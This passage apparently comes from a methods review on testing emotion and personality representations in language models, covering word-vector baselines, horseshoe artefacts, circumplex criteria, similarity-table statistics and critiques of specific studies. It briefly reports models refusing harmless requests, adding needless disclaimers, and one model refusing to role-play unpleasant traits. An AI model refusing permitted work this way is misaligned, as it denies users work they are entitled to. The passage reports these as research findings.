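| 1 | Word frequency | 0.42 |
| 2 | Concreteness | 0.64 |
| 4 | Specificity of meaning | 0.43 |
| 5 | Valence | 0.50 |
| 7 | Dominance | 0.38 |

Hollis and Westbury did not label any component "arousal". Yet 37 of the 300 components correlated with arousal ratings after a strict correction for the number of tests, almost as many as the 38 that correlated with valence. When they shuffled the numbers within each word's vector, no component correlated reliably with either rating. They also cite several studies that predicted arousal ratings well from vectors of this kind. Fixed word vectors can therefore contain information about arousal even when none of their leading components is an arousal axis.

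Their word list covers the whole vocabulary, not just emotions, which is probably why frequency and concreteness come before valence. Emotion words differ less in concreteness, so valence can more easily be the first component among them. The study still shows that a method with no layers, stories or conversation can produce a valence axis. For Gemma, the safest reading of the arousal result is that the layers bring arousal onto a leading component. Showing that the layers create it would require fitting an arousal probe to all the components of the embedding-based vectors and finding that it fails on new emotions.

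The baseline must also average over the same tokens as the main analysis. Hollowell discusses a 2025 study by Zhang and Zhong in which emotion probes on the token embeddings did no better than chance. The study used only the last token of each text, which may be a full stop or a word such as "it". That token's embedding carries only its own meaning, whereas averaging over a whole story pools the meanings of all its words. A probe on a later layer can succeed at the last token because earlier layers have moved information there from the rest of the text. Comparing that probe with a last-token embedding baseline would make the layers look like the source of all the information about emotion, even though some of it was already in the embeddings of earlier tokens.

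### Word vectors from outside the model

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated four published analyses that had decoded places, dates, pain and emotion from language models, this time using fixed word vectors from other sources, including word2vec. For emotion, Barenholtz took 709 stories that the open model Qwen 2.5 7B had written about 12 emotions, under the same ban on emotion words as in the Claude study, and represented each story as the plain average of its words' vectors. On topics left out of training, these averages separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the set of word vectors.

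Stories written under a ban on naming the emotion still contain lexical clues to it. Stories about grief, for example, share words for funerals, empty rooms and tears. Even the vector for the emotion's name, built without any stories, picked out a substantial part of the signal.

The word vectors did less well elsewhere, predicting the coordinates of places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Barenholtz found that Llama's advantage was mostly in putting places in the right country. Within a country, all the methods ordered places poorly. Vectors learned for each Wikipedia article, which distinguish places with the same name, closed much of the gap without any neural network layers.

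One could divide an emotion result the same way. A layer might beat the word vectors because it separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions more cleanly, or because it also orders the unpleasant ones from mild to severe. Only the second would suggest a graded valence axis that the word vectors lack. Barenholtz treats the baseline as a lower bound on what word associations can do, because these vectors represent "sharp" the same way in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". A model that beats them may therefore only have learned better word associations.

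### Counting words

A bag-of-words baseline can be strong. When Hollowell matched emotions between two halves of the story topics, word counts alone gave the right match for 87.7 percent of the 171 emotions in one direction and 88.3 percent in the other, compared with 0.6 percent for guessing. Removing the emotion names from the counts made no difference.

The networks did only slightly better. The success rate on the same split was 87.7 to 92.4 percent with vectors from a single model and 87.1 to 91.8 percent with vectors from two different models. A set of stories about one emotion, covering fifty topics, evidently has a recognisable vocabulary whatever the topics are. Any test that measures only whether a method can tell the 171 emotions apart is therefore a poor test of the network.

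But word counts could identify "serene" perfectly in every set of stories without placing it near "calm" or far from "furious". Hollowell's word-count result therefore doesn't explain the valence correlation. To test whether word counts could explain it, a researcher would have to extract principal components from the counts and compare them with the human ratings, as for the activations.

The word-count baseline in *From Encoding to Generation* reached 54.6 percent, against 63.6 percent for the best layer of a small Llama model. The baseline counted the words in each text and gave less weight to words that are common everywhere. The texts were short descriptions that people had written of their own experiences, and some contain obvious clues, such as "scared" in a description labelled "afraid".

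The best layer beat the 10 percent expected from guessing by 53.6 points and the word counts beat it by 44.6, so the counts alone achieve 83 percent of the layer's gain. The researchers chose the layer using only the training data, so searching 29 levels didn't inflate its score of 63.6 percent. With 800 test descriptions, the nine-point gap between the layer and the counts has a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 14 points, if we treat the two scores as independent. The layers therefore add something, but much less than the comparison with guessing suggests. Accuracy rose from the token embeddings through the early layers and peaked at layer 11, which suggests that processing the words in context helps.

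### Removing the words or the context

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) tests how much a valence axis depends on vocabulary. The researchers built the axis from nine short emotion stories and tested whether it separated positive from negative film reviews. With the original stories, the AUC was above 0.83. When they replaced every content word in the stories with an invented word and kept the grammar, the AUC fell to about 0.52, almost the same as for random directions.

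The paper concludes that the signal is in the meaning of the stories. The test does rule out sentence structure as the source, because the signal was lost when invented words replaced the real ones, even though the sentence structure was still there. But the test can't distinguish a model that represents the stories' meaning from one that only registers their words. Invented words remove both, so a bag-of-words method would also have failed.

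Scrambling the text keeps the words and removes most of the context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) used this control to study how similarly different language models arrange concepts. The researchers pooled the words from their context sentences and reassigned them at random. They measured the agreement between models on the real and scrambled contexts using centered kernel alignment. They also compared the models with two sets of fixed word vectors.

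Agreement was clearly highest between models that read the real contexts. The reported effect size means that a randomly chosen real-context value exceeded a randomly chosen value from any other condition at least 91 percent of the time. Context therefore contributes to the arrangement the models share. This rules out word co-occurrence as the whole explanation, but the words could still supply part of the arrangement, so the paper goes too far when it says that co-occurrence is ruled out. The agreement is also between models, so it doesn't show that context makes them more like people.

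The same control would suit the emotion stories: shuffle the words within each story before passing it through the layers. Any arousal axis that remained could not depend on who did what to whom. But scrambled text is very different from a model's training data, so losing the axis might also mean that the layers don't work normally on such input.

### Does it matter that the table is learned?

A defender of the emotion map can object that the embedding table is part of the model. Gemma 2 27B's table has 256,000 rows of 4,608 numbers, or about 1.2 billion parameters, which were learned in training along with the rest. If the table puts "afraid" close to "scared", the model has learned something about fear. Finding that structure in the table shows where it is located but doesn't make it false.

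*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) sorted the vectors in the token embedding table of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, into clusters and read through them. It found that the table is rich in information about meaning, and that its vectors are not mere placeholders to which the later layers give a meaning.

The objection is right about the claim that the model's representations of emotion are arranged much as people arrange emotion words. That claim can be true whether the arrangement starts in the token embedding table or in the layers, so a match at the table doesn't count against it. A match in a network with a random table would count against it, because such a network has learned nothing about emotion and the arrangement must come from the stories.

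The objection doesn't show that the network computes the arrangement from the situations in the stories, because looking up "trembled" in a table involves no inference about why someone trembled. It also doesn't show that the finding is specific to one model. Barenholtz got good results with word vectors that predate modern language models, so a valence axis in Claude or Gemma may mainly show that both learned from ordinary language. That is still a fact about the models, but most systems trained on enough text would share it.

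### Reporting the gain

Subtracting the baseline's score from a layer's score can hide a real contribution by the layer. Suppose four emotions, joy, calm, fear and gloom, are equally common, so specifying one takes 2 bits. Word counts reveal valence, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the emotion. The table shows two layers that also leave 1 bit each.

| What the layer reveals | Bits left with word counts | Bits left with the layer | Bits left with both | Gain by subtraction | Gain over the baseline in a joint probe |
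|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arousal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Conditional probing* (2021) measures the last column. The researcher trains one probe on the baseline's information plus a row of zeros, and another on the same information plus the layer's activations. The difference in their performance shows what the layer adds. Both probes have the baseline's information, so repeating it in the layer does not increase the difference.

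The baseline's score is also an estimate, and ignoring its uncertainty can create a false finding. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried to detect from activations whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions in training. The method subtracts a baseline for differences in the wording of the questions. When Braun re-estimated the baseline from different random splits of the data, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance distribution used in the significance test. Including this variation raised the p-value of the study's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

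In Gemma's map, the valence correlation rises by 0.24 between the embedding table and layer 31, and the arousal correlation rises by 0.49. If the embedding-table and layer-31 correlations came from separate sets of 45 words, the p-value would be about 0.08 for the valence rise and about 0.004 for the arousal rise. Since both come from the same 45 words, a paired comparison would be more sensitive.

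A joint analysis favours the layers more clearly. Position on the embedding table's first component accounts for 23 percent of the variance in the valence ratings. Adding position on layer 31's first component would raise this to at least 52 percent, because that component alone accounts for that much. But this analysis uses only one component from each source, and the embedding table's many other components might account for more of the variance. The fairest comparison would train one probe on all the embedding components and another on the layer, tune both with equal care, and test them on emotions left out of training.

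Researchers should report every baseline they ran and measure the trained network's gain over the strongest one. If they searched dozens of layers for the best result, they should search for the best version of each baseline too, for instance by trying different ways of weighting the words. Otherwise some of the apparent gain may only come from searching the network more thoroughly.

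## Judging a circle, a curve or a matching similarity table

Many studies of emotion in language models argue for human-like structure because the emotions form a circle or a V, or because the model's table of similarities resembles one from people. The same patterns often appear in data that have nothing to do with emotion, and two small examples show why.

### A ring gives a circle

Suppose six villages lie around a lake, and a linguist scores how similar their dialects are. Each village scores 1 with itself, 0.6 with its two neighbours, 0.2 with the villages two steps away and 0 with the one across the water. Principal component analysis of this table gives components of size

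λₖ = 1 + 1.2 cos(60° × k) + 0.4 cos(120° × k)

where k is the number of times a component rises and falls on one trip around the lake. Two components have k = 1, one following the cosine of a village's position and the other the sine, and each has size 1.4. The three components with higher k have size 0.2 each, and subtracting the average removes k = 0. The first two components therefore account for 2.8 of 3.4, or 82 percent of the variance. Plotting one against the other puts the villages at equal intervals on a perfect circle.

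Other similarity values would give the same circle, as long as similarity depends only on distance around the ring and falls off smoothly. The circle shows that the items have a ring-like order, but not where the order comes from. Russell suggested that emotion words might form a ring because each overlaps in meaning with its neighbours, and that overlap would be enough to produce the circle. A set of stories whose vocabulary shifts gradually from one emotion to the next would also be enough.

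### A line gives an arch

Now take five words that differ only in valence, with a similarity of 0.6 between neighbours, 0.3 at two steps, 0.1 at three and 0 at four. The same analysis gives these positions:

| Word | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Miserable | −0.66 | 0.41 |
| Sad | −0.49 | −0.16 |
| Neutral | 0 | −0.51 |
| Pleased | 0.49 | −0.16 |
| Delighted | 0.66 | 0.41 |

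The first component is valence, which explains 53 percent of the variance. The second explains 25 percent and separates the two extremes from the middle. A researcher might well call this second component arousal, although the example contains only valence.

The arch appears because similarity stops falling once the words are far apart. On a straight line, the squared distance between the two ends would be 16 times that between neighbours. Here it is only 2.5 times, because "miserable" is almost as far from "pleased" as from "delighted". No straight line fits these distances, so the ends bend round.

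Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out the mathematics using 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They measured the share of votes on which two members disagreed, d, and converted it to 1 − e⁻ᵈ, which compresses large distances. The resulting plot had two horseshoes, one for each party. For legislators spaced evenly along a line from x = 0 to x = 1, the first two components are approximately

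sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

The first rises steadily from one end of the line to the other, while the second peaks in the middle. With accurate distances at every range, the method would have recovered the straight line. The order of the legislators along the curves mostly agreed with an advocacy group's ratings of how liberal they were. The horseshoes therefore contained real information, but about a single political order within each party.

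Comparing equally pleasant words can distinguish an arch from a circumplex. On an arch, a word's position on the first component fixes its position on the second, so equally pleasant words such as joy and calm would have the same position on both. Claude's second component separates serene emotions from playful ones, although both are pleasant, so an arch can't explain the whole map. A more thorough test would predict arousal ratings from the first component and its square, then check whether adding the second component improves the prediction.

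### The V in Gemma and Mistral

Choi and Weber's *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* shows how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. The researchers asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to classify online comments by emotion, and kept the activations for the comments each model got right, roughly 19 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Mistral. For each pair of emotions, they trained a probe to tell the two apart and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance between them. In the resulting two-dimensional map, the emotions formed a V, with neutral at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other.

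The map significantly matched human ratings at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma, 17 of 32 in Mistral and 34 of 80 in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. Chance would produce about two, two and four such layers respectively, although neighbouring layers are too similar to count as separate tests.

Choi and Weber attribute the V to a pattern in human emotion. People tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant states as more arousing than neutral ones, so their ratings form a V too. But the horseshoe effect predicts the same shape. A probe's accuracy can't exceed 1, and in Gemma it averaged more than 0.9 at every layer, which leaves little room for opposite emotions to be farther apart than moderately different ones. When the researchers used Isomap, a method that measures long distances as chains of short steps between neighbours, the V straightened into a line, as one would expect if the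 emotions had one main order, from unpleasant to pleasant.

The match with human ratings can't settle the question, because an arch built from valence alone would also resemble the V in the ratings. Choi and Weber found broad agreement with the ratings when they used cosine distances instead, so the match doesn't depend on the probes. But cosine distances also have an upper limit. Choi and Weber also found a V in brain recordings from 123 people watching emotional video clips, but again used classifier accuracy as the distance. If that step creates the V, it would do so for both brains and models.

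The flat map also leaves out most of the structure. The participation ratio is the number of equally large components that would spread the variance as widely as the actual components do. In Gemma it was about 17, and the maximum for 20 emotions is 19.

### Circles from word statistics

Word statistics in language can have circular and linear patterns. For example, months that are close in the calendar tend to appear together in text more often than months half a year apart. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved that this pattern can be enough to produce a circle in a model's representations.

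They start from how often two words occur together compared with chance, and assume that for any two months this depends only on the time between them. Simple word-vector methods such as word2vec learn the largest components of the table of these values. The calculation for the villages then applies to the months, and each component is a wave around the year. A series of historical years has a beginning and an end, so the same reasoning gives an open curve like the legislators' horseshoe. The predicted shapes closely matched those in a large language model's activations and in word vectors trained on Wikipedia.

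The circle doesn't require months to occur together. Karkada and colleagues removed all the values for pairs of months from the Wikipedia table, and the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out "May", which has other meanings). Words such as "ski" and "beach" go with particular times of year, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it.

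The study covers months, years and places, not emotions, but it suggests why banning the emotion words from the stories may do little to change the map. Mentions of tears, parties and clenched fists could put the emotions in order, just as mentions of skiing and beaches do for the months. To test this, a researcher could count how often emotion words occur together in ordinary text, check whether that frequency depends only on their distance around the circumplex, and compare the circle predicted from those counts with the model's.

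A circle of emotions may need only text in which neighbouring emotions appear in similar contexts, just as a circle of months doesn't require a model to have lived through a year. Even if the circle comes from the text, the model might still use it. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that models use circular representations in calendar arithmetic, such as finding the month five months after November. When the context shows that "May" means the month, the circle of months also becomes rounder as the text passes through the model's layers, which fixed word vectors can't do.

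### The criteria for a circumplex

Psychologists have usually judged circumplexes by what Acton and Revelle (2004), in *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure*, call the "eyeball test": plot the items and see whether they look like a circle. A true circumplex has exactly two dimensions. Its items are spread evenly around the circle, at a constant distance from the centre, and no rotation of the axes describes them better than any other. Acton and Revelle tried ten statistics on 384 simulated data sets whose structure they knew, and only five worked. Three of the five cover the main properties:

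| Property | Statistic | Value that nearly always indicated the property |
|---|---|---|
| Constant distance from the centre | Standard deviation of the distances, divided by their mean | Below 0.10 |
| Even spacing | Variance of the angles between neighbours, in radians | Below 0.03 |
| No preferred rotation | How much a measure of clumping varies as the axes turn | Below 0.14 |

The thresholds come mainly from simulated questionnaires with 64 or 128 items, so they are only a rough guide for emotion vectors.

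Suppose the rotation test is applied to eight emotions in four pairs, with one pair at each end of two perpendicular axes. Turning the axes by 45 degrees leaves every emotion halfway between two axes instead of on one, so one rotation is clearly simpler than the other. If the eight emotions are evenly spaced, the overall picture stays the same after the turn. Four emotions at right angles, such as joy, calm, fear and gloom in the earlier example, always fail the test.

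The emotion studies mostly correlate each axis with human ratings, which tests none of these properties directly. A ring, a filled disc and four clumps can all have the same correlations. Sun and colleagues did measure circularity, using an inverted form of the first statistic in the table. Converted back to that statistic, their three scores are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.36. In the simulations, a value of 0.21 was as likely to come from an ellipse as from a circle, so these higher values don't support the claim that the points lie at a constant distance from the centre.

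Gemma's full map also departs from a strict circumplex. In the six Gemma 2 models that Hollowell compared, the first component has 2.0 to 2.5 times the variance of the second, whereas a circle's two axes have equal variance. The choice of the 171 words could explain part of that difference. The participation ratio ranges from 6.9 to 8.4, and an estimate based on each emotion's nearest neighbours gives about four dimensions. Both are too high for a single circle, but the vectors may still include a roughly circular plane.

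Researchers can also accidentally put every point at the same distance from the centre. Dividing the point (3, 4) by its distance from the centre, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), which is 1 from the centre. Scaling every point in a plane this way puts even random points on a circle, so the test needs the unscaled positions. In thousands of dimensions, equal length only puts the vectors on a sphere. Their projection onto a plane doesn't have to form a ring, so a ring there can still be informative.

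A more formal method is Browne's 1992 circular process model, which estimates each item's angle and how well the circle explains it. Researchers then see how much worse the model fits when they force the items to be evenly spaced or equally well explained. The documentation for the software package circumplex gives an example with eight scales of interpersonal problems, completed by 1,166 students. RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.078 without restrictions and 0.185 with both. Values up to about 0.08 are conventionally adequate, and values above 0.10 are poor. The scales came out in the order theory predicted, but the gaps between neighboring scales ranged from under 20 to nearly 80 degrees instead of the predicted 45.

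If an established human questionnaire fails the test of even spacing, it would be unfair to demand even spacing of a language model. But the same example shows that a correct order doesn't establish a circle's other properties. According to Acton and Revelle, Browne's method doesn't test for a preferred rotation. Its measures of fit also assume a sample of independent respondents. The 4,608 numbers in a Gemma activation aren't independent respondents, so a researcher who applies the method to emotion vectors should estimate the uncertainty by resampling topics or stories.

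Belaref, Sadok and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in *Data-Driven Decoding of Russell's Circumplex Model of Affect*. In the first, they used recordings and transcripts of speech to test the order of the emotions around the circle. They kept only the samples whose human valence and arousal ratings fell near one of eight preset points on Russell's circle. They then averaged the network's representations at each point and searched all 5,040 possible orders for the one in which neighbours were most similar. In a network that combined speech and text, the best order matched Russell's exactly. Because every order scores the same as its reverse, a winning order chosen at random would match Russell's about once in 2,520 attempts.

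The match is therefore not due to chance, but the human ratings had already placed the samples around the circle, and the researchers had trained the combined network to classify emotions. Any network that tracked both ratings well would probably recover the order, so the result only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that the circumplex is intrinsic to the representations. The experiment also cannot test for even spacing, because the researchers discarded the samples between the eight points. In the second experiment, generic text embeddings placed finer-grained emotion terms close to where people had placed them. This tests position as well as order, but the embeddings may match people's judgements simply because they reflect what the terms mean.

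### Forcing emotions into a circle

In *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) trained networks to put emotions in a circle and measured how much performance this lost. They added a small trainable block to existing language models and trained it on 12 emotions with two main objectives. One pushed different emotions as far apart as possible, and the other made the angle between each pair match their angle on a circumplex. The table gives results with the same type of block, averaged over four datasets. The clustering score measures how well the emotions can be told apart, with 1 being perfect, and the agreement is a correlation with distances on the circumplex.

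| Model | Clustering, trained to separate | Clustering, trained on the circle | Agreement, trained to separate | Agreement, trained on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mE5 | 0.760 | 0.717 | 0.317 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.756 | 0.643 | 0.305 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.725 | 0.579 | 0.358 | 0.728 |

Training on the circle improved agreement with the circle, as expected, but made the emotions harder to tell apart in all three models. This is because 12 emotions can all be at right angles to one another in a space with many dimensions, while neighbours on a circle are only 30 degrees apart, and would be about 2 degrees apart with 171 emotions. Consistent with this, Yamauchi and Aizawa found that the circle did worst with fine-grained emotions and in high-dimensional spaces, and better with few emotions or few dimensions.

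More than two dimensions would therefore help a network distinguish "frightened" from "scared". An ordinary language model can have a circle in two dimensions and separate near-synonyms in the others, but the training objective fixed the angle between every pair of emotions, which left no room for other distinctions. Before this training, agreement with the circumplex was 0.574 in mE5 and 0.522 in the Qwen model. It fell when the researchers trained the block only to separate emotions.

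### Comparing two similarity tables

Representational similarity analysis doesn't need axes or a plot. The researcher measures how similar each pair of items is in one system, does the same in the other, and correlates the two lists. The systems can have different numbers of dimensions, and one can be a group of people. Here is an invented example with four emotions, scored from 0 to 10:

| Pair | Model | People | Word counts |
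|---|---|---|---|
| Joy and calm | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Fear and gloom | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Joy and fear | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Calm and gloom | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Joy and gloom | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Calm and fear | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Across the six pairs of emotions, the model's similarities correlate with people's at 0.80. But the pairs are not independent observations, because each of the four emotions appears in three of them. The Mantel test accounts for this by shuffling the names of the emotions in one table, so that all of an emotion's similarities move together, and recalculating the correlation each time. Four names can be arranged in 24 ways, and three of these, including the real one, give a correlation of at least 0.80. The p-value is therefore 3/24, or 0.125. A one-sided test that treated the pairs as independent would give about 0.03.

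The mistake matters more in a larger table. The 171 emotions form 14,535 pairs, and a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant if the test treated those pairs as independent.

Two models' similarity tables can match almost perfectly even when the models differ in a way that matters to the researcher. Hollowell compared the tables of the Gemma 2 models on a scale where 1 means identical, and the scores ranged from 0.992 to 0.996. Hollowell then resampled the stories for each model to see how much of the remaining gap came from the choice of stories. In 95 percent of cases, tables from the same model scored 0.998 or above, so the differences between models are real but very small. Yet the second component's correlation with arousal was 0.36 in the smallest instruction-tuned model and 0.58 in the largest. The table mostly reflects the directions with the most variance, so an axis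 with less variance can change noticeably with little effect on the overall score.

### When both tables follow the words

Two systems can also agree because both follow a third. In the four-emotion example, the word counts correlate at 0.89 with the model and at 0.89 with people. The partial correlation measures how much agreement between the model and people is left after removing what the word counts can predict:

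r(model, people | words) = (r(model, people) − r(model, words) × r(people, words)) / √((1 − r(model, words)²) × (1 − r(people, words)²))

The numerator is 0.80 − 0.89 × 0.89, which is zero when the values aren't rounded, so the word counts account for all of the agreement. The Mantel test, like other shuffling tests, can't reveal this. The six Gemma models read the same stories, so the stories are an obvious third variable in their agreement. The correlation of 0.77 between trait similarities from a language model and those from people also needs to be checked for a third variable.

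For the emotion map, a researcher could build one control table from word counts in the stories and another from fixed word vectors for the emotion names, then remove both at once. The controls must be reliable, because random error in them leaves some of the shared pattern behind. If the word-count table in the example had a reliability of 0.8, its correlations with the model and with people would fall from 0.89 to 0.80, and the partial correlation would rise from 0 to 0.44, even though the words still explained all of the shared pattern. A small partial correlation from a noisy control is therefore poor evidence that the network adds anything. Comparing tables from two halves of the stories would give an estimate of the control's reliability.

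Agreement that remains after controlling for word counts can still come from what the words mean. Only agreement that remains after controlling for both word counts and word meanings points to something in the stories beyond their separate words, such as why a character is trembling.

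## Testing trait dimensions with psychometric methods

Scores for warmth and competence may be correlated because the traits are related, or because the same questionnaire or rater produced both scores. Psychologists developed methods to separate these explanations, and those methods also work on trait vectors and on the questionnaires that researchers give to language models.

### Reliability

A score is reliable if measuring again gives about the same result. Lin distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Internal consistency means that the items for one trait agree with each other, test-retest reliability means that repeating the test gives similar scores, and parallel-forms reliability means that equivalent versions of the test agree. Language models can lack parallel-forms reliability. For example, Lin describes GPT models that reversed many of their preferences in moral dilemmas when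 researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For items with similar variances, it is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where k is the number of items and r̄ is their average correlation with each other. Ten items that correlate at 0.3 on average have an alpha of 0.81, and thirty such items have an alpha of 0.93. A long questionnaire can therefore be very consistent even if any two of its items have little in common.

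Trait scores can be highly consistent within one question format and still disagree with scores from another. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. The direct questions yielded five factors with alphas of at least 0.93. But when Contreras measured the same tendencies with multiple-choice scenarios, the ranking of the models was unrelated to their ranking on the direct questions, with an average correlation of −0.07 between the two formats.

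### Two traits measured in three ways

Convergent validity means that different measures of the same trait agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different traits don't agree too closely. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which contains every correlation among several traits, each measured by several methods.

Suppose a model plays 100 characters. A researcher scores each character's warmth and competence in three ways: by how far the model's activations extend along the direction for that trait, by the model's answers to a questionnaire, and by people's ratings of the character's behavior. The table gives two invented sets of results.

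| Correlation between | Measures share a trait | Measures share only a method |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth and competence, both by direction | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Warmth and competence, both by questionnaire | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Warmth and competence, both by behaviour | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Warmth by direction and by questionnaire | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Warmth by direction and by behaviour | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Warmth by questionnaire and by behaviour | 0.56 | 0.10 |
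| Competence by direction and by questionnaire | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Competence by direction and by behaviour | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Competence by questionnaire and by behaviour | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Warmth by one method and competence by another | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.11 |

In the middle column, measures of warmth agree much better with each other than with measures of competence, even when the warmth and competence measures use the same method. This supports treating warmth and competence as separate traits that all three methods detect.

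In the right-hand column, two measures of warmth correlate no more strongly than warmth measured by one method and competence measured by another. Correlations are high only within a method. This could happen because the warmth and competence directions both respond to how positive a text is, because the model agrees with most questionnaire items, and because people who like a character rate it as both warm and competent. The warmth questionnaire could still have a high alpha, so a researcher who used only one method would not notice the problem.

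Campbell and Fiske set four criteria. The correlation between two measures of the same trait should be clearly above zero. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, the traits should be related in much the same way under every method. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three criteria to personas played by language models. The average correlation between two measures of the same trait was 0.73. Of 360 tests, 99 percent met the first criterion, but only 68 percent met all three.

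### Human and model tables for 385 traits

The human table that Geng and colleagues compared with activations from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct draws on 77 million ratings of 2,000 fictional characters.

To build the model's table, the researchers needed a vector for each scale, such as joyful–miserable. Another language model wrote ten everyday scenarios in which people at the two ends of the scale would act differently. Qwen then played five characters from each end and responded to every scenario three times as each character, giving 150 responses per end. A third model scored the responses from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those that scored clearly towards one end. The trait vector is the mean activation at layer 20 for one end minus the mean for the other.

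The correlation between the two tables was 0.77, and none of 10,000 shuffles in a Mantel test came close to it. Some of this agreement could come from synonyms. To check this, Geng and colleagues grouped traits that people rate as nearly interchangeable and dropped all pairs within a group. This removed about a fifth of the pairs and lowered the correlation to 0.71.

The vectors are also fairly reliable. Vectors built from different pairs of opposite characters for the same trait typically correlated at about 0.6. Treating the five pairs as test items gives a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.88. However, all five pairs responded to the same scenarios, so part of this consistency may come from the scenarios rather than the trait.

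The first principal component accounts for 37 percent of the variance in the trait vectors. Its main scales include knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and vague–precise, and Geng and colleagues interpret it as competence. The second, which they interpret as warmth, accounts for 22 percent and includes warm–cold and friendly–unfriendly. These labels come from reading the scales with the largest weights, which is weaker evidence than a correlation with separate ratings of warmth and competence.

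The first component might partly reflect writing style. Another of its main scales is small vocabulary–big vocabulary, and a knowledgeable character will probably use longer words and more exact sentences. The vectors would pick up this difference because they average activations over the model's responses. Removing the first component from every vector still left a correlation of 0.61 between the two tables, so the match doesn't depend on that component alone.

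The match may also depend on which end of each scale is more desirable. The traits whose relations match best include empath–psychopath, bitter–sweet and positive–negative. Someone who knew only that empathy and sweetness are good could predict that they go together. A researcher could test this by building a third table from ratings of how desirable each end is, removing what it predicts from the other two, and checking whether they still match.

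Geng and colleagues don't describe a word-similarity baseline among their controls. This is a serious gap, because similarity in meaning predicted people's trait ratings well in Semin and Greenslade's experiment, and because Geng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which language models' encodings of trait words had a similar structure to people's. To run the baseline, a researcher would take fixed word vectors for the two ends of each scale, subtract one from the other, and correlate the resulting table with the human one. If the correlation also reached about 0.7, the scenarios and the layers would have added little to the match. The synonym control can't rule out word similarity as the explanation, because words such as "brave" and "confident" can be related in meaning without being interchangeable.

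### Characters chosen from the human ratings

Another problem is that Geng and colleagues chose the characters in the prompts using the same human ratings that produced the human table. For each scale, they took the five characters with the highest ratings and the five with the lowest. A typical prompt told Qwen that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning.

If people rate the same characters as cunning and ambitious, the two traits are close in the human table. They will also tend to share characters in the prompts, which makes their vectors similar even if Qwen represents no connection between cunning and ambition. Suppose each character added only its own random pattern to the activations. The vectors of two traits that shared three of the five characters at each end would then correlate at 0.6. Overlap is common in the study because the 385 scales have 3,850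 places for characters but use only 877 different characters, so each appears more than four times on average.

Geng and colleagues write that they built the vectors one at a time, with no information about how traits relate to each other. The calculation used no such information, but the choice of characters indirectly supplied some.

They did test how much the names matter, using the 220 traits for which three kinds of prompt all produced a usable vector:

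| What the prompt named | Correlation with the human table |
|---|---|
| The trait only | 0.635 |
| The characters only | 0.707 |
| Both | 0.775 |

The first row is the best estimate of the match without this problem. The correlation is still strong, but the tables share about 40 percent of their variance instead of 60. The second row shows how much the characters can contribute, since those prompts didn't name the trait.

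The drop from 0.775 to 0.635 may overstate the problem. Qwen often refused to act out unpleasant traits when it had no character to play, and on a third of the 54 morally loaded scales it gave too few usable responses for the harmful end. The remaining traits may also have had fewer or weaker examples, which would make their vectors noisier and lower the correlation.

Giving each trait its own characters wouldn't solve this. The most cunning characters would still tend to be ambitious, so their responses would reflect both traits. A better control would be to assign characters at random and ask each one to act cunningly in some responses and honestly in others. Another option is to leave characters out, as *The Assistant Axis* (2026) did when it built vectors for 240 traits from instructions that encouraged or discouraged each one.

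Geng and colleagues also tested their vectors on quoted lines from 256 characters who had not appeared in the prompts. They measured how far Qwen's activations for each character's lines extended along every trait vector, and compared the results with people's ratings of the character. The median correlation across the 385 traits was 0.33. The quotes contain almost no trait words, so the vectors don't just detect those words.

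When the researchers shuffled the traits, no result was as high as with the unshuffled traits. But this doesn't show that the profiles distinguish one character from another. Fictional characters share some traits, so a method that gave every character the same typical profile could also beat shuffled traits. To test discriminant validity, one would check whether Michael Corleone's profile matches the ratings of him better than the ratings of other characters.

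### When the model supplies the trait scores

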